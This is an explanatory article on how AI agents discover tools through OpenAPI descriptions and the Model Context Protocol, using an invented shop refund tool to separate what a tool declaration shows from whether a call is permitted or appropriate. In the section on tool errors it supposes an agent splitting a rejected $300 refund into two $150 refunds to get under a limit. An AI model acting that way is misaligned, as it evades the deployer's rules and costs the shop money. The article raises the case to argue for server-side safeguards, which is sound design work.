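# Capability discovery standards for AI agents: what MCP and OpenAPI reveal about tools, and what they leave undecided

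## What capability discovery is and what question it answers

Capability discovery is the exchange by which a program, called the client, learns what a service can do and how to ask for it. The client receives a declaration, a machine-readable description the service's provider publishes that gives the name, purpose and inputs of each operation. The two main standards for writing declarations are OpenAPI, which describes services that programs reach over the web, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lists operations for language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

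Discovery matters to AI safety because a model that can look up an operation and call it can change things outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or sending money. But discovering how to send a refund doesn't settle whether a particular customer should get one, and a good deal of confusion about AI agents comes from conflating these two questions.

### APIs and the origins of OpenAPI

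An application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations that one program offers to other programs. A shop's website uses one to charge a card through a payment company, and a phone app uses one to fetch a weather forecast. On the web, the calling program sends a request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers also use, and usually gets back structured data instead of a web page.

For years, programmers did the discovery. They read the documentation, worked out which operation they wanted and wrote code that called it. If the documentation was vague, they could experiment or ask someone. OpenAPI moved part of that documentation into a file that software can parse. The format was originally called Swagger. In November 2015, the software company SmartBear, which held it by then, contributed it to the new Open API Initiative, whose founding members included Google, IBM, Microsoft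 and PayPal (Linux Foundation, *New Collaborative Project to Extend Swagger Specification for Building Connected Applications*, 2015). Sturgeon's *A brief history of OpenAPI* says the specification was renamed in 2016 and that many tools still have "Swagger" in their names.

The OpenAPI Initiative writes in *What is OpenAPI?* that the format is meant to let people and computers "discover and understand the capabilities of a service" without its source code, further documentation or a look at its network traffic. The format is intended to remove guesswork about how to call a service. A programmer and her employer usually decided in advance whether to call it, when they wrote the code that set the conditions for the call.

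### Agents, tools and the origins of MCP

An agent postpones that decision until the moment of use. Here, an agent is software in which a language model chooses which calls to make to outside systems to reach a goal. The model produces only text, so a surrounding program must carry out the calls and show the model which tools are available. A tool is an operation offered to a model with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs.

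A schema formally specifies which fields and values a request or response may contain. In *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, Gaikwad (2026) gives the example of a project-management tool called `create_task`, whose schema requires a project identifier and a title of at most 200 characters, and accepts a priority only if the value is low, medium or high. Software can therefore reject a call with the priority "urgent" without any information about the project, but it cannot tell from the schema whether anyone needed the task.

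Anthropic developed MCP because every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI application, according to its November 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Connecting ten applications to a hundred services this way would take up to 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and service implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it as open source. In MCP's terms, the host is the application that runs the model, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the host's connector to one server.

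In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The fund belongs to the Linux Foundation, which is also OpenAPI's parent body.

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. This is the project's own count. A build machine that reinstalls its packages every night can add thirty downloads a month without any new user, so I would not use this figure to estimate the number of agents, let alone the number of calls.

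According to Gaikwad, developers generate many MCP servers automatically from existing descriptions such as OpenAPI files. An operation that a provider described years ago for programmers can therefore appear in a language model's list of tools, and anything the provider left out of the description will also be missing from the tool.

### How a tool list reaches the model

The client requests a list of tools from a server, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. The host then places some or all of the list in the model's context window. This window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, also holds the user's request and any standing instructions. The model reads all of this and produces the name of a tool with values for its inputs. The client sends the call to the server, and the result goes into the context window for the model to read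 before its next step.

The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) includes a message diagram with separate stages for discovery, tool selection and invocation. Discovery and invocation take place between the client and the server, while selection takes place between the model and the client. The server therefore influences the choice only through the description its owner wrote, which the model uses to select a tool.

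Because the list arrives as text, its order and wording both matter. The same page advises servers to return their tools in the same order every time, partly so that a model's operator can reuse its earlier processing of an identical stretch of text. The wording matters more because it can change what an agent does. A programmer reads the documentation once and then writes code, which keeps working the same way even if someone later rewrites the documentation. Gaikwad points out that an agent works from the descriptions each time it plans a step, and picks operations by matching their descriptions to its goal. If the provider rewords a description, the agent may behave differently right away, even though nobody has changed its code.

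Gaikwad's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that one independent author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. He states the point about matching as a fact about agents, not as an experimental result, and bases his advice on it. There is little to dispute about the mechanism itself, since MCP's advice about ordering presupposes that tool lists end up in the model's context. How well models choose from those lists is a separate empirical question.

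The model does not always read the whole list. An agent connected to many servers may have thousands of tools, and their descriptions take up room that the task needs. Anthropic offers a search function that fetches a definition only when the model needs it. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports the company's claim that this can cut the text by more than 85% in set-ups with several servers. The model still chooses a tool by reading descriptions, but from a shorter list.

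### A refund tool

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. An online shop puts an agent to work answering its customers' messages. This makes the shop the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its rules. The company that handles the shop's payments offers a refund operation, and the agent's list of tools contains this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
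  "description": "Refund all or part of the payment for an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in US dollars"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The shop has rules of its own about refunds:

- Without a supervisor, the agent may refund at most $200 at a time.
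- Without a supervisor, it may refund at most $500 to any one customer within 30 days.
- No refund goes out while a card dispute is open, that is, while the customer's bank is considering whether to take the payment back from the shop. Otherwise the customer might get the money twice.

The entry works well as a declaration. Thanks to the standards, a model with no prior information about this payment company can read it and form a valid call on the first attempt, but the entry includes none of the shop's rules.

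### Four questions about a call

Before the agent sends a refund, one can ask four different things about the call:

1. Does the tool exist, and how does a client call it?
2. Is its description true?
3. May this caller use it?
4. Should the caller use it in this case?

People often blur these questions in everyday language. "The agent can issue refunds" might mean that a refund operation exists, that the payment system will accept the agent's request, or that the shop is willing to let the refund go ahead. The word "capability" is just as ambiguous. Keeping the questions separate matters because different parties have the answers, and because the answer to one can be yes when the answer to the next is no.

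The entry above deals with existence and use. There is an operation called `issue_refund`, and it needs an order number and an amount.

Whether the description is true depends on the software behind it. Suppose the payment company changed its system to count in cents and forgot to update the entry. The agent would ask for 150, meaning $150, and the customer would receive $1.50. The entry would be unchanged, and the call would still satisfy the schema.

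The payment system checks whether the caller may use the tool, in two steps that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is calling, in this case the shop's agent, and authorization determines what that caller may do.

Whether the agent should refund this order depends on business context, meaning the facts outside the declaration that determine whether a call is appropriate at a given moment. These include the call's purpose, the state of the records, and the shop's limits and legal duties. For this refund, someone has to know what the customer has already received in the past 30 days and whether a dispute is open. Those facts can change between messages while the entry stays the same.

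Capability discovery was designed to show which tools exist and how to use them. The OpenAPI Initiative describes the purpose of its format this way, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) says its request for a list of tools is used "to discover available tools". The standards offer some help with the other questions, but less than one might hope.

A declaration is the provider's own account of its tool, so it is not independent evidence that the account is true. The Model Context Protocol partly addresses this problem by requiring clients to treat the optional hints about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

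Discovery is less cleanly separated from permission. An MCP server may list only the tools the caller has permission to use, and such a list gives some information about what the caller may do. The same page still requires servers to implement access controls, and Gaikwad warns that documents that make an API easy to discover do not replace authorization. These documents also make the API easier for hostile programs to find.

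In this case, the model mostly decides whether to make the call. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

In *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), Anthropic has since acknowledged a related gap: tool names and descriptions cover what a server can do but not how to handle specific use cases. To address this, it lets servers publish "skills" alongside their tools, which are written guidance that may include step-by-step procedures or a playbook for a particular organisation. This guidance mainly helps an agent do a job well, and an agent that knows how to process a refund properly may still not know that one is due. I think a playbook could give the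 model the shop's three rules as text, but the agent would still need to look up the refunds of the past 30 days and the state of any dispute, and then follow the rules.

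## What an OpenAPI description tells an agent

The payment company in the refund example may not have written its `issue_refund` entry by hand. *The MCP Layer Is Being Built Outside The Contract* (Lane, 2026) counts at least seven vendors that build MCP servers from existing API descriptions. Kin Lane, who runs the web API site API Evangelist and collects the OpenAPI documents that companies publish, thinks almost nobody writes an MCP server by hand. If he is right, most tools reach an agent through a conversion that can lose or alter what the provider wrote.

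### The parts of the document

An OpenAPI document is a text file in YAML or JSON, two notations for nested lists of named values. The payment company's document might look like this:

```yaml
openapi: 3.2.0
info:
  title: Payments API
  version: "4.1"
servers:
  - url: https://api.payments.example/v1
paths:
  /orders/{order_id}/refunds:
    post:
      operationId: issueRefund
      summary: Refund all or part of the payment for an order.
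      parameters:
        - name: order_id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              required: [amount]
              properties:
                amount:
                  type: number
                  description: Amount in US dollars
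      responses:
        "201":
          description: Refund created
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: object
                properties:
                  refund_id: { type: string }
                  status: { type: string, enum: [pending, paid] }
        "409":
          description: Amount exceeds what is left on the order
          content:
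            application/json:
              schema:
                type: object
                properties:
                  refundable_amount: { type: number }
      security:
        - shopLogin: ["refunds:write"]
components:
  securitySchemes:
    shopLogin:
      type: oauth2
      flows:
        clientCredentials:
          tokenUrl: https://auth.payments.example/token
          scopes:
            refunds:write: Issue refunds
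```

The `servers` list gives the base address for every call. Providers often list a test address next to the live one, and unless they label the two, an agent cannot reliably tell which one processes real payments.

Each entry under `paths` is an address relative to the server. An operation is one HTTP method, here `post`, at one path. The braces mark a placeholder, so a refund for order 8812 goes to `/orders/8812/refunds`. An agent can guess from the path that a refund belongs to an order, but API designers name paths this way by habit, and OpenAPI does not enforce it.

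The `operationId` is a unique label for the operation. Lane notes that it was meant to supply method names for generated code, and that providers often omit it or let software generate one like `getUsersV2ById_1`. The `summary` describes in plain English what the operation does, and agents rely on it most when picking a tool.

The parameters and the request schema put the order number in the path and the amount in the body. They set no bounds on the amount, so `type: number` allows both -50 and 1,000,000. The payment company could add a minimum and a maximum, but these would apply to every shop that uses the API, which makes the schema a poor place for one shop's $200 limit. The schema also doesn't show where to find an order number when the customer has only mentioned "the blue lamp I bought in May". Gaikwad advises providers to offer a lookup operation that turns a name into the identifier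 the other operations need.

The `responses` section pairs each HTTP status code with a schema. An agent can tell from it that a successful refund starts as `pending` or `paid`. The provider would have to explain in prose how long a refund stays pending and whether anyone can still cancel it.

The `security` field specifies the kind of credential the payment system requires for the operation and the scope (a named permission) that the credential must carry. It does not show whether the agent holds such a credential.

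Much of the above is optional. IBM's *OpenAPIとは* ("What is OpenAPI") lists the required parts as a version number, an `info` section and at least one of `paths`, `components` or `webhooks` (calls that the service itself sends out). A document can therefore be valid without a summary for any of its operations. IBM calls the document a contract between the provider and its users, but says it has no legal force.

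### Finding the document

A developer usually gives the agent the address of an OpenAPI document. RFC 9727, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2025, lets clients look for the document automatically. A provider that follows the standard places a catalogue at `/.well-known/api-catalog` on its own domain, with links to its APIs and preferably to a description of each. A client that knows only the domain name `payments.example` can then request `https://payments.example/.well-known/api-catalog` and follow the links. Adoption is voluntary. The catalogue lists whole APIs, so the client still has to open a document to learn about any single operation.

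Gaikwad also mentions llms.txt, a short plain-text index of documentation for models. It is a community convention with no standards body behind it. He recommends generating any such file from the same source as the human documentation so that the two stay consistent.

### From operation to tool

Sethi, in *OpenAPI to MCP*, walks through the conversion on the blog of the integration vendor Truto. The post ends by advising readers not to build their own converter, so its warnings about difficulty deserve some discount, but it shows the mechanics with before-and-after examples that a reader can check. A generator does roughly the following:

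1. It selects operations. An API with 200 operations would otherwise become 200 tools, whose descriptions would take up 15,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) by Sethi's estimate. Many generators filter by `tags`, the labels that OpenAPI offers for grouping operations.
2. It makes a name, either from the `operationId` or from the provider, the resource and the method. `issueRefund` becomes `issue_refund`.
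3. It picks a description. Sethi's order of preference is the summary, then the longer description, then the bare method and path.
4. It copies in shared schemas. An OpenAPI document can define a schema once and refer to it from many places, whereas a tool's schema has to stand alone.
5. It merges the inputs. OpenAPI keeps path, query, header and body values apart, and the generator puts them into one flat list. This is how `order_id` and `amount` came to sit side by side in the refund tool.
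6. It turns the schema for a successful response into the tool's output schema and leaves the error schemas out.
7. When a call arrives, the server puts each value back in its proper place in the HTTP request and adds the credential. The model never handles the credential.

The rules in step 3 vary between generators. *api to mcp* uses the operation's description and falls back to its summary, the reverse of Sethi's order. So two generators can produce different tools from the same document, and the difference may affect which tool an agent calls.

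Merging an operation's inputs into one flat object can cause errors when two of them share a name. Sethi considers an operation with an `id` in the path for an account and another `id` in the body for a user. One proposed fix keeps the path value and drops the other, on the assumption that the two are almost always the same, but in this example they identify different things. The fix Sethi prefers keeps separate schemas for the query and the body, and sends each value wherever its name appears. But a flat object can hold only one value called `id`, so this fix can't send different values to the two places either. Renaming one field to `body_id` does work, but the new name appears nowhere in the provider's documentation.

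Lane observes that a provider writes descriptions for a developer who has the rest of the documentation open in another tab. But a model choosing between tools needs to know when to use each one and what it does not do. Generators and their owners fill the gap with their own text, some of it guesswork. In Sethi's example, the source document contains a true-or-false parameter called `include_deleted` with no description. In the finished tool, its description is "Include soft-deleted contacts." A soft delete is one that the provider can reverse, and nothing in the source document establishes that deletions on this service are soft.

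Providers can supply better text through an Overlay, a companion format from the OpenAPI Initiative. The gateway vendor Zuplo's guide, *OpenAPI Arazzo & Overlay* (nate, 2026), compares an Overlay to a patch: a list of changes, each with a target in the original document and either new content to merge in or a part to remove. API Evangelist's *OpenAPI Overlays for MCP and AI-Agent Enrichment* (2026) uses one to rewrite the description of an operation on a shop's products. The new description includes a warning not to use the operation to correct a typo or a price, followed by "There is no undo; confirm intent before calling." This is far more useful than a one-line summary, but Gaikwad cautions that models follow written warnings like "call this carefully" unevenly. He prefers a field that software can act on.

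The loss of error schemas matters less than it first appears. If the agent asks for a $150 refund and only $90 is left on the order, the payment system returns a 409 error with the figure of 90. The server marks the result as an error and can pass the figure on as text, which a language model can read. But the agent can't learn from the tool in advance that this error exists or what it will contain. Timeouts are worse, because the agent gets no response and has to decide whether a second attempt would pay the customer twice. Gaikwad's remedy is an extra input called an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, so that the service can return the original result instead of acting again. The tool has no such input because the refund document doesn't include one.

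### What an HTTP method promises

The refund document has no field for the operation's effects either. The nearest thing is the HTTP method.

RFC 9110, the IETF standard that defines the meaning of HTTP requests, classifies methods by whether they are safe and whether they are idempotent. A client using a safe method, such as GET, asks for no change on the server. Sending the same idempotent request twice is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. PUT and DELETE are idempotent but not safe, and POST is neither.

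MCP's optional hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. A generator has no OpenAPI field from which to copy these, so, Lane reports, generators infer them from the method. He grants that this gets them most of the way in telling reads from writes. He then gives three cases in which the method misleads:

| Operation | What the method suggests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE, with recovery for 30 days | The data is gone | The provider can restore it |
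| POST that charges a credit card | Some kind of write | The customer pays |
| POST to `/search` | Some kind of write | Nothing changes |

A generator that looks only at the HTTP method has to give the search, the card charge and the shop's refund the same hints, because all three use POST. No single set of hints is right for all of them. Treating the search or the recoverable DELETE as dangerous leads to a needless check, while treating the card charge as routine costs money.

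The search case has a partial remedy. OpenAPI now supports QUERY, a method for searches whose criteria go in the request body (Mitchell, 2025, *What's new in OpenAPI 3.2*). A provider that moved its search from POST to QUERY would distinguish it from the card charge, which would remain a POST, but it would also have to move its existing clients to the new method.

Lane wants OpenAPI to have a proper field where providers can mark an operation as destructive. He argues that this is a fact about the operation, and that people who write test software and retry logic or review changes have had to guess at it since well before agents came along. This seems right, but a yes-or-no field would be hard to fill in. Lane calls the card charge irreversible, yet the shop can refund it. A mistaken refund is harder to reverse, since the shop must ask the customer to pay again. Neither operation deletes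 anything. Providers would need to agree on a definition of "destructive" before they could be relied on to mark the same operation the same way.

### Lane's census of published documents

Providers don't have to wait for an official field, because OpenAPI lets anyone add extensions, which are custom fields whose names begin with `x-`. In August 2026 Lane scanned all 17,615 OpenAPI documents he had gathered from 7,213 providers, in their original published form, to see whether a convention for agent tools was forming this way. He found 1,993 different extension keys, used 486,028 times in total. He then picked out the ones that concern presenting an API to an agent as tools.

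Ten providers (0.14%) had such keys, and together they used thirteen different ones. Four of the keys roughly mean "offer this operation as a tool", and three hold a second description for the model to read instead of the developer's.

The name `x-mcp` alone has at least three meanings:

- In the documentation software of the company Redocly, it describes an existing MCP server so that a website can display it.
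- In openapi-mcp-generator, a widely used open-source program, it is a true-or-false switch that decides which operations become tools.
- On operations in published documents, it is sometimes a switch and sometimes a structured object, with no public definition that Lane could find.

Lane says Redocly's version of `x-mcp` appears only at the top level of a document, which would help to tell it apart. Redocly's *OpenAPI extension* page, which labels the feature experimental, also allows it on single paths and operations, where `x-mcp.docs.hide` removes them from the MCP server's list. The two versions are therefore harder to tell apart than he thought. Suppose the payment company writes `x-mcp: false` beside its refund operation to keep agents from using it. openapi-mcp-generator would create no refund tool, but software built to Redocly's definition is designed to read a structured object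 there and might still list the refund. The defaults don't help, since openapi-mcp-generator includes every operation that nobody has switched off.

Lane acknowledges that his census misses extensions that never reach a published document. The vendor Speakeasy documents an extension for MCP that he considers the best design he found in public, yet it never appears in his documents, although 34 other Speakeasy extensions do. Speakeasy's instructions have the provider apply the extension through an Overlay while building the server, so the settings stay out of the published document. Salesforce's *OpenAPI Extensions to Automatically Create Agent Actions* describes another key, `publishAsAgentAction`, that takes effect when a company deploys its API. This key is also missing from Lane's thirteen.

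The 0.14% figure therefore measures what providers publish, in a large but non-random collection, not the share of providers that have prepared their APIs for agents. It is still the relevant figure for anyone who generates tools from the public document. The payment company may have spent weeks choosing which operations to offer and writing careful descriptions for its own MCP server, but an agent whose tools come from the public file doesn't benefit from that work.

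The OpenAPI Initiative's public registry of extensions offers a remedy for clashing names, and adding an extension takes a single text file. In *Redocly Already Knows How To Register An OpenAPI Extension* (2026), Lane counts 36 entries, 29 of which are the Initiative's own. His main worry is `x-internal`, an unregistered key that 69 providers use 4,060 times, typically to mark operations that outsiders shouldn't use. He believes most software that doesn't recognise the key ignores it. A generator that ignored it would turn an internal operation into a tool, leaving only the provider's access controls to stop an outside agent from using it.

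Useful information goes unused for the same reason. In *Speakeasy Has Thirty-Six OpenAPI Extensions And Zero Registered* (2026), Lane finds keys that specify how an operation splits long results into pages and when a client may retry a failed call. These keys would spare an agent some guesswork, but software from other vendors has no definition of them to look up.

### The proposal to describe intent and effects

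The request for an official way to declare effects is discussion #5255 in the OpenAPI project's public repository, *Proposal: Standardized operation intent/effects metadata for agent-ready OpenAPI*. Its backer offered a working demonstration, a schema for the new fields and a format for permissions that a gateway could enforce at run time. One person asked whether the existing tags might be enough. The user shaalin objected that sorting operations into categories is different from stating what they mean, and the person who had asked agreed.

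Lane says the maintainers wanted to try the idea as an extension first, because agents have no industry-wide standard for such fields yet. He thinks this was correct in March 2026 but has become less so each month, as vendors ship incompatible versions. His evidence could also support waiting. The three meanings of `x-mcp` suggest that vendors don't yet agree on what they want to express, and a field added to the specification too early would be hard to change later.

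For now the idea remains an extension. The account shaalin publishes a schema called *x-intentops-semantics*, which classifies an operation and records its effects, the sensitivity of its data and its level of risk. The repository describes these patterns as incubating. Version 3.2.1 of OpenAPI made no significant changes, according to the release notes in OpenAPI Initiative's *OAS 3.2.1 Released!*, so official support would have to come in 3.3 or later. Lorna Mitchell, one of the maintainers, told Coelho (2026), in *MCP Predictable Release Cycles, EU Recommends OpenAPI, and more with Lorna Mitchell*, that her work on 3.3 includes a way to attach several links to each operation, so that an agent can find more background. The links give the model more to read, but they don't give software a field to check. A separate group at the OpenAPI Initiative planned to spend the first half of 2026 studying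 what extra information language models need, including signals of intent.

The OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* already includes one extension for agents, `x-agent-trust`. A provider can use it to require a minimum level of trust, such as "L3", from an agent that calls an operation. The extension does not describe the operation's effects.

If the proposal succeeded, the refund operation would carry an official label marking it as a high-risk movement of money. A host could then hold every refund for a supervisor's approval instead of guessing the risk from the POST method. That would be an improvement, but the label would be the same whether the customer is owed the refund or has already received it.

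### Describing sequences of calls with Arazzo

Arazzo, another format from the OpenAPI Initiative, comes closer to the particular case, because it describes how several operations fit together. An Arazzo document lists steps, the values that pass between them and the conditions under which each step counts as a success. The shop's rule about card disputes could become a workflow like this one, if the payment company also offered an operation for looking up an order:

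```yaml
workflows:
  - workflowId: refundUndisputedOrder
    inputs:
      type: object
      required: [order_id, amount]
      properties:
        order_id: { type: string }
        amount: { type: number }
    steps:
      - stepId: checkDispute
        operationId: getOrder
        parameters:
          - name: order_id
            in: path
            value: $inputs.order_id
        successCriteria:
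          - condition: $response.body#/dispute_open == false
      - stepId: refund
        operationId: issueRefund
        parameters:
          - name: order_id
            in: path
            value: $inputs.order_id
        requestBody:
          payload:
            amount: $inputs.amount
```

If a dispute is open, the check fails and the workflow stops before the refund. An agent working from the OpenAPI document alone would have to work out that it should check for disputes. The workflow puts that check before the refund, so ordinary software can run the steps without the model having to reason about disputes.

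MCP servers can offer prompts, which are stored requests with blanks to fill in. Lane also notes that their parts match an Arazzo workflow's name, summary, description and inputs almost exactly, so a provider could write a workflow once and offer it to agents as a ready-made request. He adds that nobody is reading Arazzo this way yet.

The shop's rule of $500 per customer in 30 days requires adding up earlier refunds, but Arazzo's conditions compare values without summing them, so the payment company would have to supply the total. If the agent also has the plain `issue_refund` tool, it could call that tool directly, because a workflow only describes steps and doesn't block other calls. The shop would have to offer the workflow and withhold the tool. The OpenAPI Initiative's plans for Arazzo after version 1.1 include functions, steps that call MCP tools, and steps that involve a person. Steps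 that involve a person would let the shop include its supervisor in the workflow.

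## How an agent discovers tools through MCP

Once a payment company has turned its operations into tools, the shop's MCP client fetches them from the company's server while the agent is running. The rules for this changed a great deal with the specification of 28 July 2026. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which each request names a method and each reply repeats the request's number. The specification uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options, and several of its safeguards are only recommendations.

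### The optional first message

A client may begin with `server/discover`, which asks for the protocol versions a server supports, the features it offers and its name. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* requires every server to support this request. The main part of the payment server's reply might be:

```json
{
  "supportedVersions": ["2026-07-28"],
  "capabilities": { "tools": { "listChanged": true } },
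  "instructions": "Look up an order before refunding it.",
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
      "name": "Payments Server",
      "version": "4.1"
    }
  },
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}
```

"Capabilities" here are the parts of the protocol that the server supports, so `tools` means only that the server offers tools. The client can't tell from this whether any of them handle refunds. The `instructions` field is free text for the model on how to use the server, so the payment company can use it, along with the tool descriptions, to influence what the agent does.

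A client can skip `server/discover` and send any other request straight away. If the server doesn't support the client's protocol version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and Model Context Protocol (2026) advises the client to retry with one of those. Sending `server/discover` first is more useful when the server is a program on the user's own machine, because there is no HTTP status code to reveal that the server is outdated. In that case, a client that can handle both old and new servers should send it first.

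The `serverInfo` entry holds a name and version that the server reports about itself. The protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises clients to use them for display, logging and debugging, not for security decisions. If the shop waived its approval step for any server named "Payments Server", anyone could avoid approval by giving their server that name. The version number is also unreliable, because an owner can change every tool and leave the version at 4.1. A host that needs to know which server it has reached has to use something the server's owner can't make up, such as the web address that the shop's staff entered when they set up the connection.

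Earlier versions of MCP required each connection to begin with a handshake. The client sent `initialize` with its protocol version, name and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and both relied on that exchange for the rest of the connection. This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and spread requests among them. A copy that had missed the handshake lacked its results, so the operator had to route each client back to the same copy or keep the results in shared storage. The July release removed the handshake. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it published the release candidate, the client now sends the same information with every request, in a field called `_meta`, so any copy of the server can answer.

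### The list and the tool definition

The client asks for the tools themselves with `tools/list`. A long list arrives in pages, each with a marker that the client sends back to get the next one. For the refund tool, the reply might contain:

```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "title": "Issue a refund",
      "description": "Refund all or part of the payment for an order.",
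      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "order_id": { "type": "string" },
          "amount": {
            "type": "number",
            "description": "Amount in US dollars"
          }
        },
        "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      },
      "outputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
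          "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
          "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pending", "paid"] }
        },
        "required": ["refund_id", "status"]
      }
    }
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The client uses the `name` to call the tool, and it should have no more than 128 characters and no spaces. Besides the name, description and input schema, the Model Context Protocol specification defines these optional fields:

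- `title` and `icons` exist for display to people.
- `outputSchema` sets out the data that comes back. If a server publishes one, its results must fit it, and the client should check that they do.
- `annotations` hold the hints about the tool's behaviour.

The refund tool's schema now includes the line `"additionalProperties": false`. Without it, a JSON schema accepts fields that nobody defined. If a customer had paid in euros, the model might add `"currency": "EUR"` to its call. The call would pass validation, and a payment system that ignored the unknown field would send dollars. Servers must validate the inputs they receive, so with the new line the call fails before any money moves.

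Tool names can collide when an agent uses several servers. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but the shop might also connect to a gift-card company's server that has its own `issue_refund`. The specification recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier. That identifier shouldn't be the name in `serverInfo`, since two servers can share that too.

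### Keeping the list current

Every list comes with a lifetime. The `ttlMs` value of 300,000 milliseconds means the client should treat the list as fresh for five minutes, and after that fetch it again the next time it needs it. A client can also open a stream with `subscriptions/listen`, and the server should then send a short message whenever its tools change. The message invalidates the stored copy without describing the change, so the client has to request the whole list again.

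Lifetimes were added because announcements alone worked badly. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced them, explains that many clients and servers have trouble keeping a stream open for long periods, and that without a lifetime a client can't tell a list that changes daily from one that changes every second. But the lifetime is an estimate, because the payment company can change its tools at any moment. A client may also keep using an old list if it can't reach the server to get a new one.

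McCaffrey considers an overlong lifetime a minimal danger, because clients can ignore it or fetch the list early. That is reasonable when the provider has withdrawn a tool, since the call fails and the client can take the error as a sign that its list is old. The danger is greater when a tool keeps its name but changes its meaning. Suppose the client fetches the list at 10:00, and at 10:02 the payment company switches from dollars to cents and correctly updates the description. Until 10:05, a client that doesn't listen for changes may still show the model the old entry, and the customer again receives $1.50 instead of $150 without any error. The server can't detect the mismatch because the call doesn't record which definition the model read. The company could avoid this by renaming the field to `amount_cents`, since calls based on the old entry would then fail.

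The `cacheScope` value determines who may reuse a list. Any client or gateway may store a public list and give it to any user. They may reuse a private list only with the same authorization, so they need a separate copy for each access token. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) recommends "private" for lists that vary by user.

If the payment company mistakenly marked a supervisor's list as public, a shared gateway could pass it on to an agent with fewer permissions. That agent would see `issue_refund` and might call it, and only the server's own access controls would stop the refund. The specification therefore forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` alone to restrict access. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, MCP's official Python library marks every list as private with a lifetime of zero unless the developer chooses otherwise, so a "private" label doesn't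 show that a server has filtered its list.

### Calling the tool

Once the model has picked a tool and filled in the values, the client sends `tools/call`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "8812", "amount": 150 }
  }
}
```

The full request also includes the protocol details in `_meta` and a credential if the server requires one. It does not include the conversation with the customer. The payment server can check the order against its own records, but it receives the agent's reason for requesting the refund only if the tool has an input for it.

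The server returns a result, a request for more input (such as a user's confirmation), or one of two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was wrong, for instance because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error means the request was well formed but the operation failed. The client should show tool execution errors to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again.

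Tool execution errors include both incorrectly formatted dates and breaches of business rules, but retrying is appropriate only for the first. Suppose the server enforced the shop's limit of $200 per refund and rejected a request for $300. An agent that treated the rejection as a mistake to correct could send two refunds of $150 instead. The shop's monthly limit of $500 per customer would not stop it unless the customer had already received more than $200 that month.

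A lost reply is also risky. Earlier versions let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July release removed that feature, so a client whose connection breaks has to resend the call as a new request with a new number. The server can't use that number to recognise a repeated refund, so the tool still needs Gaikwad's idempotency key.

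### What a tool list may depend on

The July specification is strict about why a list may differ from one request to the next. A server may vary its list according to the authorization that comes with the request, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. The list may also change over time. But it must not vary by connection or "as a side effect of other requests on the connection". For the payment server, this works out as follows:

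| What happens | May the list change as a result? |
|---|---|
| The client presents a token with different scopes | Yes |
| The payment company installs a new version of its server | Yes |
| The shop moves to a different subscription plan | Yes |
| The client disconnects and connects again | No |
| The agent looks up an order and finds no open dispute | No |

The old rules allowed the case in the last row. A server could offer a `connect_database` tool and, once the agent had called it, add `query` and `list_tables` to its list. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the new rule, gives this as an example of what servers may no longer do. A server must now list all three tools from the start.

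The old arrangement depended on sessions, periods in which a server kept a record of what a client had done. Alexander argues that server authors couldn't rely on them because the specification didn't define when a session began or ended. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user quit, and web applications typically started one with each page load. A tool that became available after the first call could therefore disappear before the second, or appear in an unrelated conversation.

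Sessions also prevented clients from reusing tool lists. If an agent split its work among 20 subagents that each used five servers, the host had to request 100 lists, because each server could give each subagent a different one. Now the host can request five lists and share them, provided the subagents use the same authorization.

Few servers seem to have needed the old behaviour. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source repositories, 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code, and 2.5% used it to store application data. A language model classified the repositories, and the results are not weighted by usage, so a popular browser-control server counts the same as an abandoned experiment.

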